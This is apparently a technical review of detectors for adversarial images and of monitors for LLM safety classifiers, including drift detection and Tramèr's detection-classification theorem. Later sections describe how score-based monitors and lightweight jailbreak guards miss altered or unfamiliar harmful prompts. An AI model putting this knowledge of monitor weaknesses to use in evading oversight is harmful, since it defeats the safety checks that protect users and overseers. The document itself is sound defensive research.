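A fixed attack is one that the attacker hasn't adapted to the detector. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) built a detector from local intrinsic dimensionality (LID). They computed each image's LID in every layer of the classifier by comparing the image with 100 random ordinary images. A logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, then combined the values from all layers into one score.

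On CIFAR-10, this detector's AUROC ranged from 82% to 99.8% across five attacks, compared with 65% to 98.7% for a detector based on kernel density. Ma and colleagues trained both detectors on adversarial images as well as clean ones, so they used more information than distance from the training data.

They also included images with random noise of the same size as the attacks, which the detectors had to treat as harmless. The results are therefore better evidence for claim (a) than the PixelCNN likelihoods, which fell just as much for harmless noise. But for the strongest attack, the LID separated adversarial images from the others only in the classifier's last few layers, and most clearly in the last one. An image's position there largely reflects the answer the network is about to give, so the detector may be picking up something odd about the wrong answer rather than a lack of training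 images similar to the altered one.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean instead. They measured it in several layers and again used logistic regression to weight the layers' distances. The table gives each detector's AUROC, in percent, for a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. For the first three columns of results, each detector was trained on images from the attack it was tested on. For the last three, it was trained only on images from FGSM, the simplest attack. The kernel density detector also used the network's confidence.

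| Attack | Kernel density | LID | Mahalanobis | Kernel density, FGSM only | LID, FGSM only | Mahalanobis, FGSM only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIM | 82.3 | 96.3 | 99.6 | 16.2 | 95.4 | 98.9 |
| DeepFool | 81.1 | 88.5 | 91.6 | 76.8 | 71.9 | 78.1 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 55.9 | 82.2 | 95.8 | 56.3 | 77.5 | 93.9 |

The Mahalanobis detector does best in every comparison. Lee and colleagues report a figure of 95.8% for it on the Carlini–Wagner attack. They describe this in their introduction as the detection rate at 5% false alarms, but in their results they list it as the AUROC. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 95.8% would correspond to a detection rate of about 79% at 5% false alarms.

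The 16.2% for kernel density is far below the 50% expected from guessing, so the detector ranked most BIM images as more normal than clean ones. Ma and colleagues saw a similar reversal for a detector based on the network's uncertainty, which had an AUROC of 2.65%. They suggest that BIM pushes images well past the decision boundary, where the network is less uncertain than it is about ordinary images. For kernel density, this would mean that the altered images land in a dense part of the wrong class, the opposite of what claim (a) predicts in that embedding.

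The two papers also report different results for the same measure. On CIFAR-10 images altered by a Carlini–Wagner-type attack, the LID detector's AUROC was 98.9% in one and 82.2% in the other. The networks, the detectors' training data and probably the attack settings differed. This gap is larger than most of those between methods in the table, so a detector's published score is a poor guide to how well it will work on another network.

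Changing an attack's settings can be enough to make a detector miss most altered images. *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) reports tests of the LID detector against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which was set to produce increasingly confident errors and used no knowledge of the detector. The detector caught 89% of the altered CIFAR-10 images at the lowest confidence setting and 40% at the highest, even though it was trained each time on images made at the same setting. Its AUROC fell much less, from 99% to 83%.

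Ma and colleagues also tried an attack that took their detector into account, and it failed on at least 95.7% of images. But such defences generally lost most of their reported protection against attackers who knew about them. For example, the accuracy of PixelDefend, which Song and colleagues built on PixelCNN likelihoods, fell from 46% to 9% under such an attack.

### A detector based on gradients

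In December 2025, Razmjoo and colleagues introduced a detector that uses the intrinsic dimension of a set of loss gradients, taken with respect to the weights in the classifier's last layer. The gradient for an input shows how training on that input would change those weights. The detector adds a new input's gradient to a reference set of gradients from ordinary images, then estimates the set's intrinsic dimension again. It raises an alarm if the estimate is unusually low or high.

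The table compares its detection rates on CIFAR-10 with those of the best of the ten earlier methods in the paper.

| Attack | Gradient dimension | Best earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 96.4% | 86.9% |
| PGD | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| BIM | 98.4% | 84.0% |
| DeepFool | 92.7% | 80.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 100.0% | 77.9% |

On MS COCO, a collection of larger photographs, the detection rates were between 85.4% and 95.3%.

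Razmjoo and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate, but they set the detector's thresholds at the 10th and 90th percentiles of the values for clean images, so about 20% of clean images should be falsely flagged. If 1 input in 1,000 were adversarial, only about 1 alarm in 200 would be correct, even if the detector caught every attack.

A more serious problem is that the published procedure computes the gradient using the input's true label, which isn't available in deployment. When the classifier is wrong, the loss for the true label is high and the gradient is usually large, so using that label helps to reveal the error. The detector could use the predicted label instead, but the published rates may not hold then.

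The comparison leaves out kernel density, the LID detector and the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues. The results for these detectors are AUROCs from other networks and attack settings, so we can't rank the new detector against them. Razmjoo and colleagues also say they focused on attacks that don't adapt to the detector and left stronger ones for later work.

### A robust detector implies a robust classifier

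Researchers had turned to detection partly because it looked easier than robust classification. A detector only has to flag that something is wrong with an image, not identify what the image shows. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that, with unlimited computing time, robust detection can handle perturbations at most twice as large as robust classification can.

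In this theorem, a detector is a classifier that may also reject an input. It is robust at ε for an input x if it classifies x correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right class or rejects it. From such a detector, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a class, return that class.
2. If it rejects the input, search within distance ε/2 for any other input that it accepts, and return the class of that one.

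This classifier is robust at ε/2. Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2, to x̂, and the detector rejects x̂. The search must find something, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it. Whatever input x′ the search finds, its distance from x is

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The detector gives no wrong class within ε of x, so the class of x′ must be right.

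For example, let inputs be single numbers, with x = 0 in class A. The detector answers A up to 0.4, rejects everything from there to 1, and answers B above 1, so it is robust at ε = 1. If an attacker moves x to 0.5, the search covers 0 to 1, where the detector accepts only inputs it labels A. If the attacker moves x to 0.7, the search covers 0.2 to 1.2 and may return B. The guarantee therefore holds only for moves of up to 0.5, half the original ε.

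The theorem also has a converse. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 becomes a detector that is robust at ε if it rejects every input with a differently classified point within ε/2. If this detector accepted an altered input x̂ with a wrong class, every point within ε/2 of x̂ would have that wrong class, including the point halfway between x̂ and the original input x. This is impossible because the halfway point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right. The detector also rejects any clean image within ε/2 of a boundary, so its accuracy on clean images is only as high as the classifier's robust accuracy.

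These constructions are impractical because searching all the inputs around an image takes far too long for a neural network. But they need no extra training data, and Schmidt and colleagues showed for Gaussian classes that a lack of data can prevent robustness no matter how much computation is available. Tramèr therefore argues that researchers should be as surprised by a claim of robust detection at 8/255 as by a claim of equally accurate robust classification at 4/255.

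This applies to any detector that measures distance from the training data. Even if every adversarial example lay where the data density is low, a score that reliably detected this would make it possible to build a much more robust classifier from the existing data.

### What published detectors were claiming

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims of 14 published detectors. For each one, the accuracy that counts rejected attacks as successes is at least

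1 − (false-alarm rate + share of attacks missed + ordinary error rate)

The figure for missed attacks came mostly from fixed attacks, which Tramèr treated as the worst possible. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the implied classifier would have been more robust than any known at the time, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. The table shows three detectors based on measures of the training data. The attack budgets for the first two are Euclidean lengths, and the budget for the third is the largest change to any single value.

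| Detector | Dataset | Budget ε | Claimed accuracy at ε, counting rejections | Best known classifier at ε/2 in 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | at least 43% | 36% |
| LID | MNIST | 4.2 | at least 99% | 72% |
| Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 | at least 81% | 59% |

The claim for the Mahalanobis detector still looks too good. It implies a classifier with 81% robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 10/255, but in 2026 the best published classifiers reached about 75% to 77% against smaller perturbations of up to 8/255.

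The theorem does not disprove these claims, since a very slow classifier might be more robust than any fast one. The best certified results closely fit a factor of two, with a detector doing about as well as a classifier did at half the perturbation budget. The classifier was provably right on 39% of CIFAR-10 images at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, and the detector on 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255.

Passing the test also doesn't prove that a detector works. The gradient detector of Razmjoo and colleagues detects 98.4% of BIM attacks at a budget of 0.03, with about 20% false alarms. These results imply a classifier with robust accuracy of at least 78%, minus the classifier's ordinary error rate, at a budget of 0.015. Ordinary adversarial training had already reached about 79% near that budget by 2021. The implied accuracy is unremarkable because the false alarm rate is so high, but an untested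 attack could still get past the detector.

### Confidence stays high when text embeddings drift

Inputs can also change without an attacker, in which case the monitor doesn't have to withstand the worst possible alteration. For example, many safety classifiers, which flag harmful text, take embeddings from a large language model as input, and those embeddings can change when a developer updates the model.

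In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated this kind of drift. They trained a logistic regression to recognise toxic reader comments from their embeddings, then added random noise to the test comments' embeddings and rescaled the noisy embeddings to length 1. At a noise level of σ = 0.02, AUROC fell from 85% to about 50%, which is no better than guessing.

The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73. It made 72% of its errors with confidence above 0.8, and when it reported a confidence of 0.9, it was right 56% of the time. A developer who watched only the average confidence might not have noticed that the classifier had stopped working.

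However, the drift was larger than the turn of about 1° in the embedding that Sahoo and colleagues describe. Their formula adds noise of 0.02 to each of 896 coordinates, for a total length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.6 and a turn of about 31°. They list the size of real drift after model updates as unknown. The fall to chance is also hard to explain from their own estimate that a typical score is about 1.7 times the size of the noise, because noise of that size would reverse only about 5% of the answers.

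A distance score would probably have detected this drift, though Sahoo and colleagues did not test one. The usual measure of closeness for text embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way. Random noise of length 0.6 lowers a comment's similarity to every training example by about 14%.

Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, found a similar problem with real text. They trained lightweight classifiers, which use the frequencies of words and short character sequences, to recognise prompts that try to make a language model produce harmful output. The classifiers did well on new prompts from the same sources. On five collections not used in training, they all scored below 0.43 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms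 that are real. The classifiers labelled 72% of the unfamiliar attacks harmless with high confidence.

Majhi and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar vocabulary, which has almost no weight in such a classifier. The proportion of unfamiliar words in a prompt is a simple measure of how poorly the training data cover it, but these classifiers don't use it to lower their confidence. This is a problem when a larger model checks only the cases the classifier is uncertain about. In one such system, only 20% of the unfamiliar prompts reached the larger model, which raised F1 from 0.435 to 0.573.

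### Distance and errors in code

*Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens, October 2026) directly measured how errors depend on distance from the training data. Its classifiers predict whether C or C++ code has a security flaw. The dataset pairs 8,065 flawed functions with their repaired versions, so guessing gives 50% accuracy.

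They measured each test function's distance from the training data as one minus its cosine similarity to the closest training example. For this they used embeddings from an early layer of CodeBERT, a network trained on code, rescaled so that every direction had equal variance. They then sorted the 1,690 test functions by distance into ten equal groups. From the closest group to the farthest, the classifier's accuracy fell from 83.4% to 47.9%, and the share of repaired functions it wrongly flagged rose from 16.7% to 63.1%.

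Even so, distance predicts individual errors poorly. The AUROC, here the chance that a random error is farther from the training data than a random correct answer, was only 59.3%. This is compatible with the earlier result because accuracy differs most between the nearest and farthest groups, and most functions lie between them. Refusing to answer for the farthest 40% of functions would raise accuracy from 61.4% overall to about 67% on the rest.

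Distance also worked as a warning for a different network, though less well. As distance in CodeBERT's embedding grew, the accuracy of a larger language model on the same task fell from 68.0% to 53.9%, while its average confidence fell only from about 0.81 to 0.78.

The functions farthest from the training data did not have the highest error rate. Code with flaws disclosed in 2024, later than the training code, had the greatest average distance, at 0.705, and the classifier's accuracy on it was 57.4%. Code from software projects left out of training was closer, at about 0.65, but accuracy was lower, at 51.7%. Accuracy also varied widely between kinds of flaw at nearly the same distance. The classifier was right for 72.2% of functions involving writes outside a program's allotted memory and 54.2% of those involving memory the program had already released, though their average distances were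 0.546 and 0.566.

Part of the difficulty is that a flawed function and its repaired version often differ by only a few symbols, so their embeddings are close together and almost equally far from the training data. But a classifier that gives both the same answer must be wrong about one. On the three kinds of unfamiliar code, the classifier got both functions in a pair right only 19% to 23% of the time, less often than the 25% expected from guessing each one separately.

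The labels of neighbouring training examples add some information that plain distance lacks. Ievtushenko and colleagues compared each repaired function's distance to flawed training code with its distance to repaired training code. The classifier wrongly flagged 58.8% of the tenth of functions that were closest to flawed code relative to repaired code, and 9.4% of the tenth that were farthest. The AUROC was 63.6%, but it covers only repaired functions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 59.3% for plain distance. Hagai and Weiss's guarantee for the nearest-neighbour classifier is based on the same kind of comparison.

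### Monitoring a stream of scores

A monitor can also look at many inputs together, which may reveal a change that no single input shows. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, June 2026) describes a monitor that compares the classifier's scores for the latest 100 or 200 prompts with those for an earlier reference set. For each possible score, it computes the share of prompts in each set at or below that score, and it raises an alarm if the largest difference between the two shares exceeds a threshold. For example, if 90% of reference prompts but only 60% of recent ones score at or below 0.5, the largest difference is at least 30 percentage points.

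Leong tested the monitor in 800 runs, using four safety classifiers and five constructed changes in the prompts. It succeeded in 86.8% of them, meaning it raised an alarm after the change and raised none on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100, detecting the change took about 40 prompts on average. Every failed run had a false alarm, either before the change or on the unchanged stream.

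These tests were fairly easy because the reference prompts were harmless and most of the new ones were harmful. A classifier that still worked would have given the new prompts higher scores and set off the alarm. As Leong acknowledges, the experiment measures how well the monitor detects a change in scores, not how well it detects a loss of accuracy.

A test on harmless prompts more closely resembles accidental drift. When one classifier's traffic included computer code, creative writing and long conversations as well as ordinary requests, the false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. The clean data used to set a threshold must therefore resemble what users send, which training data may not do.

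The monitor also misses changes that affect few prompts. In a simulation, it reached an 80% detection rate only when at least a fifth of the prompts came from the new source. A method that adds up small deviations over time detected the new source when it supplied only 4% of the prompts, but needed about 930 prompts to do so. On mixed harmless traffic, that method gave false alarms almost every time in one run and 6.6% of the time in another. Leong did not find out why.

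Leong compared embeddings instead of scores on a smaller set of 120 runs and detected every change, with false-alarm rates between 0% and 10% depending on the classifier. Each comparison used only prompts from after the change, which made the task easier than it would be in use.

### When the text is a deliberate attack

A monitor that relies on a classifier's scores can fail when the classifier does. Leong collected 22 prompts that someone had altered to fool one of the four classifiers, and tested that classifier's monitor on them. The monitor missed the attack in 38 of 40 runs, because the classifier gave most of these prompts the same low scores as harmless ones.

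Another classifier, which the alterations had not targeted, gave the prompts an average score of 0.78, compared with 0.05 for harmless text. Its monitor raised an alarm in 14 of 40 runs. All the runs reused the same 22 prompts, so they show how this kind of monitor can fail but can't be used to estimate how often it would fail.

Tramèr's proof that a robust detector can be turned into a robust classifier applies to text as well as images, because it requires only a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, such as the number of words changed. A detector that withstands any change of up to ten words can therefore be turned into a classifier that withstands any change of up to five, though the classifier may be too slow to be practical.
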